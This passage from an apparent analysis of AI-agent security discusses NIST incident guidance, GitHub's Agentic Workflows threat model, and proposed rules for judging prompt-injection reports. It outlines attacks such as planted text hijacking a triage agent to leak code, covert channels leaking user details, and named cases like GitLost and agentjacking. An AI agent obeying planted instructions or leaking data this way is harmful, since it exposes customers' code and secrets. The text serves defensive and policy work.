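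NIST and two security agencies had published advice on incidents with AI agents eleven days earlier. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the advice's central term, "control incident", covers only actions that nobody instructed. An attacker's planted text counts as an instruction, so a hijacked triage agent would fall outside the definition.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. That seems a little harsh, because if planted text makes an agent leak a company's code, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which NIST has older guidance. The article's stronger complaint is that the advice on monitoring covers the model, the harness, the machine and the network, but leaves out identities and access tokens. In the triage example, a log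 of what the token was used to access would be the best evidence of a leak.

The advice on preparing for rogue agents still applies to hijacked ones. Minimal privileges, single-use machines and strict lists of allowed network addresses limit what either can do, and teams should expect both to find misconfigurations.

### What a vendor should publish

To complete the last step of the method, a customer needs to know what the vendor assumes. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the documentation for Agentic Workflows, is a good model. It describes an adversary who can take over the agent's container and make it do anything its privileges allow. It also names the parts that everything else depends on, such as the firewall and the operating system's kernel, and explains what each layer doesn't protect against.

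GitHub also identifies the model proxy as a feature that customers might mistake for a boundary. The proxy carries requests to the model and keeps the key out of the agent's container, but it doesn't verify who sent each request, so malicious code inside the container could presumably still use the model at the customer's expense.

GitHub's exclusion of covert channels is less satisfying. These channels pass information through something that isn't meant to carry it, like the choice of links that once leaked a Claude user's details. Leaving them out may be sensible because they are very hard to close, though GitHub gives no reason or advice. Customers need to be told that, as a result, an agent shouldn't be able to read anything that would cause serious harm if it leaked.

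GitLost shows how a good threat model can still leave a customer exposed. GitHub's threat model assumes an adversary who may abuse legitimate channels, which describes the attack well. GitHub also states that the checks on an agent's output don't protect against overly broad permissions. Together, these statements make the leak the customer's responsibility. But GitHub had not documented the flaw when The Next Web reported on GitLost, so customers would have had to connect the two statements themselves.

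Vendors should also explain how they judge reports. Past disputes over scope dragged on partly because companies and researchers argued about each attack from scratch. A threat model suggests a fairly simple set of rules:

- If an attack defeats a control that the vendor said would hold, it is a vulnerability, even if it begins with planted text. DuneSlide is an example.
- If an attack succeeds because the user couldn't see what they needed to see, the vendor has to correct the display or take over the assumption. GhostApproval belongs here.
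- If an attack works only because a user ignored a clear and accurate warning, it is out of scope.
- If the model obeyed planted text and no other control was on the path, the vendor should say publicly that the model is the only defence there.

The last rule covers agentjacking without requiring anyone to call the attack a vulnerability. Customers would learn from it that connecting an error tracker to an agent with a shell means relying on the model's judgement, and could then decide whether to require approval for commands.

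Such a list would help attackers a little, and vendors may object to it for that reason, but attackers can already install the product and test it, while most customers won't. A more realistic danger is very broad exclusions. For example, "Prompt injection is out of scope" would cover almost every row in the triage agent's table, including paths that a token with narrower permissions closes. An exclusion is more useful if it names the path, the reason and the setting that a customer can change.

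The statement also has to appear where people make the decision. One sentence beside the setting, explaining the limits of automatic review, would reach more developers than Anthropic's reply to Rehberger. The statement should also include a version number, because the defaults for trust dialogs and automatic review changed several times in 2026, and a threat model written in the spring may be out of date.
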